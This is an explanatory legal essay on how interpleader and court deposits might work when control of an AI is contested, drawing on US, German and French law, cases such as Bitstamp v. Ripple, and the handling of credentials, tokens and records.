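# What an AI could deposit with a court when control of it is contested

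## Interpleader, and what it means for control of an AI to be contested

Interpleader is a lawsuit in which someone holding something that others claim asks the court to decide who gets it. Life insurers often use it. Suppose an insurer owes $100,000 on a policy, and the policyholder's widow and his first wife each claim the money. If the insurer pays the widow and a judge later prefers the first wife, it may have to pay a second $100,000. So it sues them both, pays the $100,000 into court and asks to leave the case. The two women then argue their claims in court, and the winner collects the money from the court.

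Lawyers call the insurer the stakeholder, meaning the party that holds the disputed thing and claims no interest in it (or that the court treats as neutral). The two women are the rival claimants. Handing over the money is the deposit, and the court registry is the account or custody in which the court keeps it.

In a dispute over who controls an AI, the same procedure would mean giving the AI to the court and waiting for the ruling. Whether this would work depends on what can be given to the court. No court appears to have tried it, so the argument relies on comparisons, mostly with decided cases about bank accounts, insurance money, software and company passwords.

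### How the two stages work

US federal courts handle interpleader in two steps. The judge first decides whether the remedy is available and whether the stakeholder may leave the case, and only then decides which claimant wins. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A. v. Adelman*, an order of January 2025, shows how strictly a judge can separate the steps. Maralyn Adelman had allegedly wired $87,000 to an electronics business and then asked for it back, alleging fraud. The business replied that she had bought appliances. Wells Fargo, where both of them banked, froze the money and sued them both. The judge found the bank disinterested because it made no claim to the money, and ordered it to deposit $77,000, the $87,000 less $10,000 for its legal costs. Once it paid, the bank was free of the case. The bank had suggested paying Adelman instead, and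 the business had never answered the suit, but the judge called paying her premature because who deserved the money was a question for the second step, after the bank had left.

Other judges combine the steps when no dispute remains. In *Truist Bank v. Posey* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, May 2025), Truist held $329,000 that two customers of another bank said they had lost to a Truist account holder through fraud. The account holder never responded. In a single order, the judge let Truist deposit $311,580.75 (it kept $17,419.25 for fees and costs), discharged it, and found the two customers, who had answered, entitled to the money. The judge also barred all three from suing Truist over the money. Wells Fargo had asked for the same kind of bar in Florida but did not get it, because it had not explained why the ordinary binding effect of a judgment would not be enough.

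Interpleader relieves the stakeholder of the fear of paying twice. It also spares the stakeholder what an appeals court, quoted in *Prudential Insurance Company of America v. Ronni Hollingshead* (2024), called "the vexation of defending multiple claims". Without interpleader, even a holder sure of winning every suit would have to pay to defend each one. But the protection covers only the thing deposited, not the holder's own behavior. In the Prudential case, the court accepted the deposit but refused to dismiss the claimants' counterclaims, because they had raised a genuine dispute over whether the insurer had acted properly in withholding the money.

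Leaving a dispute through interpleader also takes money and time. The law firm Bressler (2026), which surveys these rulings every quarter, lists a Nevada case over a fund of exactly $100,000 in which the insurer asked for $8,839.95 in fees. The claimants objected that the fees would reduce their money, but the court rejected the objection. *Judge allows Ameritas to deposit death benefit while heirs keep fighting* (Hilton, 2025) describes a New Jersey judge allowing an insurer to deposit a $1 million death benefit nearly a year after it had asked to. Three men were still litigating over who should have the money.

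Not everyone who holds a disputed thing can use interpleader. DRI's *Cost Efficient Resolution of Competing Claims to Life Insurance Proceeds* (2016), a guide for insurers' lawyers, explains that an insurer must be sure the benefit is payable, must be ready to pay it to whoever wins, and must not already have paid one side. The insurer's own opinion of the claims does not matter. The guide also quotes a 1977 appeals court ruling that the disputed thing must be under the filer's control, "so as to be deliverable to the registry of the court". For an AI, that last condition is the main difficulty. A court may also decline to hold the disputed thing even when it is money. Bressler's update for the second quarter of 2026 reports that a federal judge in New York sent $6.25 million back to an insurer because the two brothers who claimed it had already spent four years fighting in state court.

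### Three ways to contest control of an AI

Control of an AI is less clearly defined than title to $100,000. In practice, operational control matters most. This is the power to instruct, change, deploy or stop a running AI. Someone can have that power without owning anything, and an owner can lack it. Disputes over operational control take at least three forms, and interpleader fits some better than others.

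In the first case, two groups of directors each claim to be a company's lawful board, and each sends orders to the engineers and to the firm whose servers run the AI. This is the closest match to the widow and the first wife, since the claims exclude each other and the person receiving the orders may have no preference. Something similar happened in 2026 at Intrepid, a video game studio. According to welike.red's *Ashes of Creation director wins restraining order against own board*, a Nevada judge gave a company called TFE a restraining order that dealt with, among other things, the access credentials for the studio's technical platforms. The studio's chief executive, Sharif, sued in federal court in California five days later, and on March 4 a judge there granted an order against TFE. Anyone holding those credentials that week was in a position like the insurer's, with one court order favoring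 each side.

A dispute between a developer and a government is different because the developer both holds the AI and is a party to the dispute. The government wants uses of the AI that the developer's terms forbid. Anthropic's litigation with the US Department of War, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* follows up to October 2026, grew out of a disagreement of this kind. The developer could still file for interpleader, since the federal rule is open to a plaintiff who denies owing the claimants anything, according to one of the rulings in Bressler's first-quarter survey. But courts discharge stakeholders because they are disinterested, and a developer defending its own terms of use is not, so it would have to remain in the case and litigate. It is also unclear what the developer would deposit, since the dispute is about permitted uses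 and nobody disputes who owns the model.

In the remaining form, a developer and a customer who runs the model on the customer's own machines disagree about whether the license has ended. The developer may own the model and still have no operational control over that copy. *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic told an appeals court it has no way to control its models or shut them down once the Pentagon has deployed them. If a developer in that position deposited a copy of its model with a court, the customer's copy would keep running.

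### Who would make the deposit

An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot own the money in an account it operates, and it cannot file a lawsuit or answer one. Courts address orders about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to the people and companies behind them. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, describes a trade secrets case in which a company called Capconvert obtained an order barring the defendants from using or interacting with certain bots and AI agents. When the defendants allegedly kept using them, Capconvert asked the court to consider holding the defendants in contempt.

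The depositor would therefore be a cloud host, an escrow agent, an officer of the company, or the developer itself. The cloud host, which rents out the machines, looks most like Wells Fargo because it has what both sides want and little reason to care who wins, as long as someone pays the bill. An escrow agent, whom the parties pay to keep a copy of the code or the model, is neutral by contract. A developer is neutral only when the dispute is between two groups who each claim the right to direct it.

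Officers are a difficult case because they often have the passwords but usually also have a stake in the dispute. In *Juries.AI, Inc. v. Sheu*, a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the fired co-founder of a startup that simulates juries with AI controlled its bank account, which held more than $400,000, and a cloud account with over $190,000 in credits. He also had access to all its source code. The company said he had locked it out and thought it should be wound up. Had he been neutral, he might have asked the court to hold all of this. Instead, the company went to court first, and before hearing from him, the judge gave him 48 hours to return its property and ordered him to transfer the two-factor login to the chief executive or turn it off.

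That leaves the AI a narrow role. It can surrender what it holds, such as logins and spending power, to whomever the court or its operator names, and it can stop acting on orders whose authority is in dispute. An agent that keeps obeying one of two boards is choosing between the claimants, as the insurer would by paying the widow. An agent that obeys both may do something worse, because it could sell an asset for one board just after promising it to someone else for the other. Like the insurer, the AI need not judge who has the better case.

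### Whether a court has ever held an AI

There is no known reported case in which a court took custody of an AI or its model weights (the file of numbers produced by training and used to run the model) while rivals litigated over control. One may exist, since trial courts often make interim orders under seal or without publishing them. A few published cases come close, but in each the court did something else.

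In Juries.AI, the judge gave everything to one side. The parties ended the case within a month by agreeing to a permanent injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Jury Simulator Cofounder Blocked From Using Trade Secrets* (2025), so no one had to consider a neutral holder. Bloomberg Law's *Case: Trade Secrets/Injunctions* (2025) summarizes a Washington case in which there was a real dispute over who owned AI image-recognition software. The court barred DejaVuAI's former chief technology officer from using the technology until the dispute was decided, but it did not take custody of the software.

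A court has also arranged a very large transfer of AI material for a different purpose, as evidence in a copyright suit. In September 2026, a magistrate judge approved a protocol for the image generator Midjourney to copy the data behind five versions of its model into cloud storage run by the film studios' lawyers (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image and video data*, 2026). The copy goes to the opposing side, Midjourney keeps the original, and the material is training data, not weights.

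The game studio dispute comes closest to having a neutral party hold the contested property. Wccftech's *Ashes of Creation CEO Obtains First Legal Victory with TRO Against TFE* reports that the California judge wanted a neutral custodian in place by March 9, 2026 to hold all the passwords, credentials and source-control access to Intrepid's accounts. It is hard to see why a similar order could not cover the passwords to an AI. But this order was an injunction won by one of the claimants, and no stakeholder had asked to be released from the dispute.

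The closest case that concerns an AI product is *Candor Compass LLC v. Identivisuals SRL* (Zurn, 2026), a Delaware judgment of September 4. A startup had licensed its emotion-detection technology to Candor Compass and promised to deposit whatever it did not deliver with an escrow agent and update the deposit monthly, but it never did. The startup had stopped paying the contractors who were building the product, and in June 2024 they claimed $425,577.43 and cut off access. The contractors had the code but could not act as a neutral stakeholder because they wanted money for it. An escrow agent could have filled that role, but there was none.

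Vice Chancellor Zurn ordered the startup to transfer ownership to Candor Compass, as the contract provided. The startup had proposed a milder remedy, a continuing license with the escrow and delivery duties still in force, but Zurn rejected it partly because the court would have had to enforce it constantly. That concern applies directly to AI, because a judge can hold $77,000 with no ongoing work, but supervising technology that people are still developing requires a good deal of it. Zurn also found that the startup still depended on the contractors for access, so the judgment settled who owned the technology but did not by itself give anyone operational control of it.

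### What there is to hand over

"The AI" is too coarse a unit for a deposit. An AI and its operator hold several sorts of thing, and a court could keep some of them easily and others hardly at all. There are six to sort:

1. Money and tokens: bank balances, cloud credits, cryptocurrency, anything of value that the AI or its operator can spend.
2. Keys and records: passwords, signing keys, login devices, source code, logs of what the AI did and on whose orders.
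3. Model weights and capabilities: the weights themselves, and what a person who has them is able to do with them.
4. Operational control, which is usually what the two sides really want.
5. Running services: the work the AI is doing for customers, most of whom have no part in the quarrel and may not know about it.
6. Promises: undertakings by the operator about what the AI will and will not do before judgment, perhaps with money behind them.

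## What a deposit in court has to achieve

Whether a court could usefully hold any of these six depends on what a deposit is for. No US statute or rule lists the purposes, but most are evident from the wording of the rules, and the rest from the drafters' notes and a few cases where a full deposit was impossible.

### The three US rules

The strictest rule is section 1335 of the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*. A stakeholder can use it if they hold money or property worth at least $500 and at least two of the rival claimants are citizens of different states. The stakeholder must deposit the money or property in the court registry, "there to abide the judgment of the court", or give an interpleader bond, a guaranteed sum that they forfeit if they disobey the court's later order. Because this is a condition of jurisdiction, a stakeholder who does neither cannot bring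 the case under section 1335.

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 22. Interpleader* (2010) has no such condition, and its text does not mention a deposit. It applies when several people's claims may expose someone to "double or multiple liability". A defendant can use it too, so a cloud host that one board has already sued could bring in the other board. But *Catch Rule 22* (2020), a law review note, explains that the rule does not give a federal court jurisdiction. The stakeholder needs another statute for jurisdiction, usually the one for disputes worth more than $75,000 between citizens of different states.

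The difference could matter if two groups of directors, all Californians, each claimed to run an AI company. The firm that hosts the AI could not use section 1335, because the rival claimants all come from one state. If the host came from another state and enough money was at stake, it could use Rule 22 and file the case without depositing anything. The judge might still require a deposit before letting the host leave the case, as the Florida judge did with Wells Fargo.

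The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 67. Deposit into Court* covers deposits in federal lawsuits generally, not only in interpleader cases. A party may deposit all or part of "a sum of money or some other deliverable thing" after notifying the other parties and getting the judge's permission. Since 1983, a party has been able to do this even if it claims the thing itself. Some courts had accepted deposits only from parties with no claim, and the committee that drafts the rules thought this too narrow, because a litigant may want to stop being responsible for something without giving up its claim. A developer that has to stay in the case to defend its own terms of use could therefore still ask to deposit something with the court.

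Neither the rule nor the committee's notes define "deliverable thing". In ordinary English it is something that one person can hand to another, which would include a hard drive or a physical security key. The authority to give an AI orders is not obviously a thing, and it can't be physically handed over. Rule 67 also requires the depositor to give the clerk a copy of the judge's order, and the committee explained that the clerk has to know what is being deposited and what to do with it. A clerk can lock a drive in a safe, but it is hard to believe that the drafters expected clerks to run a customer service system.

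### Disputes over a duty

One phrase in Section 1335 seems to avoid this difficulty. Besides holders of money and property, the section covers anyone "under any obligation written or unwritten to the amount of $500 or more". A cloud host that must follow the instructions of whoever lawfully controls an account is under an obligation. Extending interpleader to obligations of this kind is not new. The headnote to *Louisiana State Lottery Co. v. Clark and others*, an 1883 case in a federal court in Louisiana, describes interpleader as a remedy for someone who does not know which claimant should receive "a debt or duty".

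But a person under an obligation can meet the section's condition only by paying "the amount due under such obligation" into court or by giving a bond. If the host owes one of two boards a password reset, there is no amount due. The host could give a bond, which Congress added for cases where a deposit is impracticable, according to the Eighth Circuit's *Kitzer v. Phalen Park State Bank of St Paul* (1967). The court would then hold a guarantee, but the host would still control the password. The words "to the amount of $500" also suggest that the drafters were thinking of debts. A judge could perhaps read them to include a service worth that much, but the host still could not deposit the service itself.

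### Five jobs and five questions

When the insurer with the $100,000 policy pays the money into court, it achieves several separate things at once, so they are easy to mistake for one.

A party that deposits disputed money with a court gives up its power over the money and can no longer decide to pay one of the claimants itself. German law shows why this has to be final. Under the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, a debtor who makes a deposit may take it back unless, for example, he has waived the right to. If he has waived it, the deposit frees him as if he had paid the creditor. Otherwise the debt survives, and he can only refer the creditor to the deposited thing. Someone who lodges an AI's administrator password with a court but keeps the recovery email address that can reset it is in much the same position as a debtor who can still take the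 money back.

The deposit also keeps the money from both women, which protects each of them against the other's spending and debts. In *IX ZR 7/24* (2026), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, considered a lender that had collected €139,933.29 for releasing its charge over a piece of land and then concluded that it had no right to the money. The lender deposited the sum, waived its right to take it back, and named as possible recipients the man who had paid it and the unknown heirs of his dead brother. Three months later the brother's estate went into insolvency proceedings, and the administrator claimed the money for the estate. The judges held that such a deposit stays separate from the assets of every claimant, so the true creditor does not bear the risk of a rival's insolvency. One claimant also cannot collect the money alone, because the deposit office needs the consent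 of the others before it pays.

The man had not yet won, because the judges sent the case back. The lower court had asked who supplied the money, when it should have asked which debt the lender meant to pay. The judges read the lender's deposit application as showing that it meant to pay the people entitled to have the charge returned. An AI's host would also need to describe carefully what it was depositing and why. The customer named on a cloud account and the person who pays the bill may be on opposite sides of the dispute, so depositing a login "for the account holder" could start a second dispute about who the account holder is.

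A deposit must also preserve the value of what is deposited. This is nearly automatic for money, since Rule 67 requires an interest-bearing account or investment. For other property, it depends on the kind. An AI loses value unusually quickly when left idle, because its customers leave if it stops answering and a newer model may overtake it before the trial.

The court also needs something to award. The committee behind Rule 67 said in 1983 that a deposit assures the other litigants that "any judgment will be collectable". If the insurer goes bankrupt without having deposited the money, the first wife may win her case and collect very little. With an AI, the danger is instead that the court may safely hold something the parties didn't want, such as a copy of the source code when they were fighting over who runs the service.

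Finally, the court releases the insurer from the dispute. *An Act To amend section 24 of the Judicial Code* (1936), the forerunner of section 1335, directed courts to "discharge the complainant from further liability" and allowed them to stop the claimants from suing over the same property elsewhere. The power to stop those suits is now in section 2361. An insurer that has paid has nothing left to do on that policy, but a cloud host still has to keep machines running and needs someone to tell it what to do with them.

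Put as questions, these jobs give a test for anything that someone proposes to deposit:

1. Does the handover end the stakeholder's power over the thing?
2. Does it keep the thing from every rival claimant until judgment?
3. Will the thing keep its value while the court has it?
4. By awarding what it holds, can the court give the winner what the two sides are fighting over?
5. Can the stakeholder then leave, with nothing more to do?

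The answer to all five questions is yes for the insurer's $100,000, but for much of what an AI's operator holds, at least one answer will be no. A deposit can still be useful then, but the court needs another way to do the job that the deposit can't. It might issue an injunction or appoint a neutral operator, meaning a receiver, custodian or manager who runs something while the dispute lasts.

The questions can also conflict. Money keeps its value when neither side can touch it, but locking both claimants out of a service that people pay to use may also lock out its customers, leaving less to award at the end of the case.

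### How much the stakeholder has to hand over

Control of an AI is usually split among hosts, employees and customers. Few stakeholders could use section 1335 when that control is contested if they had to deposit everything in dispute before a court would hear the case. The Fifth Circuit's *Clyde Austin et al. v. Texas-Ohio Gas Company* (1955) suggests that the requirement is less strict.

Texas-Ohio was a young company seeking federal approval to build gas pipelines. It had made 95,000 of its own shares available to a man named Austin to settle its disputes with him and claims that others had brought because of his activities. It later alleged that some of the people involved were disposing of shares improperly, which could leave those claims unpaid or create new ones. So it sued 37 defendants and asked the court to decide who had rights in the stock. By then it had only 23,700 of the shares,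 which it offered to the court. It also tendered "such right or control" as it had over the other 71,300 and promised not to record a transfer of any of them on its books without the judge's order.

Three defendants argued that the court had no jurisdiction because most of the disputed stock was missing. The Fifth Circuit disagreed. Section 1335 requires the deposit of "such" property, and the judges took this to mean the property in the stakeholder's custody or possession. They did not think Congress had demanded the impossible. The rule is different for a plain money debt, where the stakeholder must pay the whole sum or give a bond.

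The Fifth Circuit found support in *Treinies v. Sunshine Mining*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1939. In that case, a mining company deposited only the dividends on some disputed shares, and the share certificates reached the court later, apparently from the defendants. A New Jersey court had taken a stricter view in *Boice v. Boice*, but the plaintiff there had given securities to one claimant to defraud the other, so the Fifth Circuit thought there were better reasons to deny him relief.

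A stakeholder cannot use the milder rule to hide property. According to the Fifth Circuit, the stakeholder must have a reasonable explanation for no longer holding all the property and must not have disposed of any of it wrongfully. It must also be ready to do whatever is reasonably necessary to recover the rest and put it within the court's power. For an AI, this rule would let a cloud host deposit the keys it has, even if a former engineer has others. An operator who had handed a set of keys to one board the week before filing would have a much harder time meeting these conditions.

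The 71,300 missing shares are the more interesting part of the case for an AI, because all the company had left was control over the list of shareholders, which it kept and could refuse to change. Whoever keeps the list of people allowed to give an AI instructions has a similar power. The tender of that control does badly on the five questions. Texas-Ohio could still have changed the list and had only promised not to. Other people held the certificates and could try to sell them. The trial judge's injunction restrained them by barring the defendants from changing the status of any of the stock and from suing the company without the court's consent. Texas-Ohio also could not leave, because it still had to keep the list.

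Under section 1335, the court probably would not have accepted the tender of control alone. The Fifth Circuit doubted that deposits serve much purpose in most interpleader cases, where it thought general principles of fairness could achieve the same result. But this statute can force a claimant to travel a long way to litigate, and the court thought it reasonable that the disputed property, or a bond, should be there when the claimant arrives. It therefore treated a deposit of money or property worth $500 as the minimum. A host that could offer only a promise to obey the judge would have to add a bond or use Rule 22 instead.

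### Things that a court cannot store

German and French law deal more directly with things that do not fit in a court's safe. Section 372 of the German Civil Code allows a debtor to deposit money, securities and other documents, and valuables. He can do this when the creditor will not accept performance, or when he is unsure, through no negligence of his own, who the creditor is. The second ground is close to American interpleader, although the debtor starts with a public deposit office and the claimants sue each other afterwards.

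The legal category of "valuables" is narrow. Under the BayHiVV's *Hinterlegungsfähige Gegenstände (Art. 9 BayHintG)*, the administrative rules for deposits in Bavaria, it covers gold, silver, gems, jewelry and other objects that are valuable, do not perish and are easy to store, such as works of art and rare books. Austria's supreme court, the OGH (2000), described valuables as things that are small, light and worth a great deal, and that people generally regard as valuables. Other movable goods can only go to a custodian whom the court appoints. A drive with a leading AI model on it would easily meet the Austrian requirements on size, weight and worth, but it is doubtful that people generally regard such a drive as a valuable. The Bavarian condition that the object not perish is also hard to apply to a model that newer ones can make obsolete in months.

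Section 383 of the German code lets a debtor have goods that are unsuitable for deposit sold at public auction, and then deposit the proceeds. If there are rival claimants, he may do this only if the goods might spoil or would cost too much to keep. He normally has to warn the creditor before selling, and the creditor bears the cost of the auction unless the debtor takes the proceeds back. If the goods have a market price, an authorized broker can sell them privately.

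Auctioning a disputed cargo of fruit replaces it with money, which won't rot, and whoever wins the dispute gets most of what he wanted. Spare servers could also be auctioned, since they are expensive to store and lose value quickly. It is less clear that the section applies to an AI model, because German law counts only physical objects as things. Even if it did, a sale would often defeat the purpose of the deposit. If two boards were fighting over who directs an AI, both would lose it to the highest bidder. The money would keep its value in the registry, but the court could no longer award control of the AI to either board.

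French law goes further and also covers duties that involve neither money nor goods. Articles 1345 to 1345-3 of the Civil Code set the rules for when a creditor obstructs performance. Under French Business Law's *Article 1345-1*, an English version of the text, if the obstruction lasts two months after a formal notice, the debtor may pay money into the Caisse des dépôts et consignations, a public institution, or place a thing with a professional keeper. If keeping the thing is impossible or too expensive, a judge can authorize its sale, and the price, minus the costs, goes to the Caisse. The debtor is free once he notifies the creditor of the deposit.

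When the duty has some other object, the debtor has nothing to deposit. French Business Law's *Article 1345-2 of the French Civil Code* releases the debtor if the creditor is still obstructing after the two months. For example, a decorator whose client still refuses to let him in by then no longer has to do the work.

The French rule would suit a cloud host that wanted to be left alone, but it was made for creditors who refuse performance. In a contest over an AI, both sides usually want the service, on their own terms. Releasing the host would also leave the winner without the service that the case was about. The rule frees the stakeholder but achieves nothing else that a deposit does. That is tolerable when the creditor caused the trouble, but much harder to justify when two creditors both want the service and one of them is in the right.

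### Rival claims that an election can settle

American employers have long had to deal with two unions claiming to represent the same workers, a problem that resembles two boards giving orders to one AI. Around 1950, a split in the electrical workers' union left several large companies in this position. Westinghouse paid $270,403.25 in union dues into a federal court in Pennsylvania and sued both unions, along with 29 of their local branches (*Westinghouse Elec. Corp. v. United Elec. R. & M. Wkrs*, W.D. Pa. 1950). General Electric had gone to federal court in New York in December 1949, asking for interpleader and for protection against a string of separate lawsuits (*General Electric Co. v. Emspak*, 1950). Its defendants included employees who had signed cards authorizing the company to deduct dues from their pay.

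A court registry can hold union dues because they are money. But a union that claims to represent the workers also claims the right to bargain for them, and an employer cannot deposit its duty to bargain with a court. Congress provided another procedure for that part of the problem in 29 U.S.C. 159(c)(1)(B), which OpenJurist reproduces. An employer may petition the National Labor Relations Board when one or more unions have claimed recognition, and the Board must investigate. The NLRB's *Employer-Filed Petitions (RM)* describes the petition as a request for an election, which is decided by a majority of votes.

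The employer deposits nothing and does not have to work out for itself which union has the better claim. It cannot leave afterwards, because it must deal with the winner, but all it needed was to know which union that was. An AI's host or operator is often in the same position, and a ruling on whose instructions count would help it more than permission to deposit a hard drive with the court.

The comparison is imperfect because labor law has a specialized agency and a group of workers whose votes settle the matter, and a contest over an AI has neither. A judge would have to decide the contest from the company's bylaws, the license or whatever else gives one side the right to direct the AI. That may take months, during which the AI would still be receiving orders from both sides.

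## Money, tokens, keys and records that a court can hold

An AI's operator probably has a bank account. If two boards dispute who may give the AI orders, a court can hold the money in that account as easily as it holds an insurer's money. With more care, it can do something similar with cryptocurrency, passwords and records.

### How money goes in and comes out

The holder pays after it has the judge's order and has given the clerk the copy that Rule 67 requires. *Registry Funds*, a notice for lawyers from the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, requires US currency drawn on a US bank and rules out cash, personal checks and checks from third parties. An operator whose AI had been earning euros would have to convert them to dollars first.

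Money deposited with a court does not always earn interest. Under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *General Order No. 20-112-1 Amended* (2026), the clerk invests deposits of $5,000 or more, and smaller ones earn nothing. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin warns that it does not put deposits at interest automatically, so a careful depositor asks the judge to address interest in the order. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts invests the money through the Court Registry Investment System, which pools deposits from many courts and buys U.S. Treasury securities. Each case has its own account and receives its share of the interest.

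Interpleader money goes into a separate pool because, for tax purposes, nobody knows whose income the interest is until the case ends. The federal tax rule, eCFR's *Disputed ownership funds*, therefore makes the fund itself the taxpayer. A disputed ownership fund is an account, trust or fund that holds money or property subject to conflicting claims of ownership, remains under a court's jurisdiction and pays out only with the court's approval. In one of the rule's examples, an insurer deposits $1 million that a dead person's current and former spouses both claim, and the money earns $12,000 before the current spouse wins. The fund's taxable income includes the $12,000 but not the $1 million. The Administrative Office handles the returns and takes the tax out of the fund.

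Withdrawing the money requires another court order. In Connecticut, the lawyers' draft of that order must state the date and amount of the original deposit, and how much of the principal and what percentage of the interest each person will receive.

### What 18 months in the registry costs

The courts charge a small annual fee for managing the money. According to the U.S. Courts' *District Court Miscellaneous Fee Schedule*, the fee is 0.10% of the money on deposit, or 0.20% for interpleader funds deposited under section 1335, and it comes out of the interest. Many federal court fees rose on December 1, 2026, but these two do not appear among the increases in the Judicial Conference's *Miscellaneous Fee Schedules*.

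Suppose a cloud host deposits $10 million that two boards both claim, and the case takes 18 months. Three-month Treasury bills paid 4.06% at an auction in November 2026, as the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (2026), in *美国财政部拍卖国债*, reported. The courts' investment system will not earn exactly that, but it buys Treasury securities, so the figure should be close. With simple interest, the sum works out like this:

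| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Interest: $10,000,000 × 4.06% × 1.5 years | $609,000 |
| Fee: $10,000,000 × 0.20% × 1.5 years | −$30,000 |
| Interest left before tax | $579,000 |
| Federal tax at 37% | −$214,230 |
| Interest left for the winner | $364,770 |

A disputed fund that holds only passive investments is taxed at a high rate because it counts as a "qualified settlement fund". Tax Notes Federal (2024) explains that such funds pay 37%, the top rate for trusts and estates, rather than the 21% that companies pay.

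The winner therefore collects $10,364,770, a return of about 2.4% a year. That may not keep up with inflation, which Gioino (2026), in *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*, described as high in October. Interest at the end also does little for a company that needed the money earlier to pay its engineers. Still, the interest makes up for most of the delay, and earning it takes no work. The court's fee for the whole 18 months is 0.3% of the fund, while Truist, the bank in the Texas fraud case, kept about 5% of its fund for fees and costs.

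### Credits and tokens

Cloud credits are harder for a court to hold than dollars because they are a provider's promise to supply computing, and a court has no account to put them in. A judge could order the provider to freeze them, but credits often expire, so after 18 months there might be nothing left to award. The order would have to extend the expiry date or let the AI's ordinary work use up the credits.

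The operator could sell cryptocurrency and deposit the dollars, which removes the risk of a fall in price but also any chance of a rise. Depositing the tokens themselves can create a tax bill. A neutral holder, meaning one that does not claim the property itself, counts as having sold it at market value when it transfers it to a disputed ownership fund. If the holder bought tokens for $1 million and they are now worth $3 million, it has a taxable gain of $2 million but no sale proceeds to pay the tax with. A holder that claims the tokens itself does not count as having sold them. An agent's transfer counts as the transfer of whoever the agent was acting for, which should protect an exchange or host that was only looking after a customer's tokens.

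### Bitstamp v. Ripple

A federal court in San Francisco has held both dollars and the key to a cryptocurrency account in a single interpleader case. According to Bitstamp's *Complaint for Interpleader Under FRCP Rule 22* (2015), the dispute began in March 2015, when someone offered nearly 99 million XRP, the currency of the Ripple payment network, for sale on Bitstamp's digital currency exchange. Ripple Labs, which develops the network's software, believed the sale broke a contract with Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of Stellar, another virtual currency organization. The contract limited how much XRP McCaleb and his family could sell each week.

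Ripple itself bought most of the XRP (96,342,361.6) for $1,038,172 and said it did so to prevent the sale from harming the company. It then demanded the money back from Bitstamp and offered to return the XRP. McCaleb's cousin, Jacob Stephenson, also claimed the money.

Bitstamp froze the accounts and sued on April 1 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (*Bitstamp, Ltd v. Ripple Labs Inc*, 2015). It called itself a disinterested stakeholder and asked to keep the money frozen. It did not have to deposit the money because it was using Rule 22. Six weeks later it asked to leave the case and pay the money to Stellar, which was not yet a party. Ripple objected the next day, and the day after that Judge William Orrick barred Bitstamp from paying anyone. A stakeholder that still has the money can stop being neutral. If Bitstamp had deposited the money in April, Ripple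 would not have needed an emergency order in May.

Bitstamp paid the money into the registry in early June. In late July, Ripple deposited the private key to the account containing the XRP it had bought, so the court then held both the price and the goods. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Joint Stipulation and Order to Dismiss This Action With Prejudice* (2016) describes how the case ended. It dates the key's arrival to July 2013, which must be a mistake because the suit began in 2015. Ripple was a rival claimant, not a neutral stakeholder, but Rule 67 allows a party to deposit something it claims for itself.

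The court never had to decide who was right, because the parties settled. In April 2016 Orrick ordered the court to send the money, by then $942,138.24 plus interest, to Stellar and the key to Ripple. That sum is about $96,000 less than the one in the complaint, and Orrick did not explain the difference in the order. Ripple was to send a letter giving an address for delivery of the key, and Orrick noted that the court had already delivered it.

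The case is good evidence that a court can keep a key safe and return it, though an attempt to deposit cryptocurrency failed in another case, Notestein v. Bittrex. The first case is weaker evidence that depositing a key protects the other side.

### The copied key

A private key is a long secret number. To send XRP, the account holder's software uses the key to compute a digital signature for the instruction. The computers that maintain the network's ledger check the signature against a public number linked to the account and make the transfer if the signature is valid. The check does not show who used the key, so anyone with a copy could still move the XRP while a court kept the key in a safe.

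Copying a key leaves no mark on the original. If Ripple had kept a copy, it could have emptied the account while the court held the key, and the 2016 order does not address copies. The risk was probably small. The ledger records every transaction, so the other side could have seen the XRP move, and the judge could have punished Ripple, which was based in his city, for contempt. That threat would be much less of a deterrent to a fired engineer who had kept a copy and moved abroad.

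A sworn statement that no copies of the key exist helps only if the person swearing it can be sure. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure with an AI agent that pays its own bills, because the agent's software needs the key to pay, and copies may also be in backups, on developers' laptops and with the cloud host. It is better to open a new account, whose key only the court's custodian has, and move the tokens there. The agent can sign that transfer itself. Anyone can check the ledger to see that the tokens arrived, and every copy of the old key then opens an empty account.

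If the custodian loses the only key to the fresh account, neither side will ever get the tokens, because a key, unlike a lost check, can't be replaced. A backup would reduce that risk, but it is another copy that someone could steal. Many networks allow an account that needs any two of three keys, so the tokens can still be moved if one key is lost. Each board could hold one key and the custodian the third, and neither board could then spend anything alone. If the boards settled, they could release the tokens together. Otherwise, the custodian could sign with whichever board won.

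Even a perfect arrangement protects only the number of tokens, not their price. The court could guarantee that 96,342,361.6 XRP would still be in the account at the end of the case.

### Passwords and records

A password usually gives access to contents that the holder cannot move to a new account, so the holder replaces the password instead. The holder sets a new one, cancels the old one, logs out every open session, and changes the recovery email address and phone number to the custodian's. The password is worth depositing only after these steps. The firm that runs the account should confirm each step, because it can see whether other logins still work, including any the depositor may have forgotten.

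If the operator deposited every password with the court, the AI would stop working. A customer service system, for example, uses credentials all day to look up orders and issue refunds. The operator can instead deposit only the owner's login, which has the power to add users, delete data and change other passwords, and leave the narrower credentials in place. The system can then keep working, and neither board can quietly take over the account. This does not settle whose instructions the people using the narrower credentials should follow.

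Records are easier because a court doesn't need the only copy, though it does need to know that nobody has changed them. They matter a great deal in a contest over control, since the judge will have to use documents to work out who had the right to direct the AI and logs to work out who actually did.

| What the operator has | What to lodge | What must stay in use |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the AI's actions and of who gave it instructions | A dated copy and its hash | The live log, which should keep recording |
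| Contracts, licenses, bylaws and board resolutions | Signed copies, including any versions in dispute | Working copies |
| Audit records, including lists of who had access and when | A copy, and a new one whenever access changes | The current access list |
| The owner's login | The new login, once the old one no longer works | A way for the custodian to use it in an emergency |
| Everyday credentials | A list of them and of who has each one | The credentials themselves |

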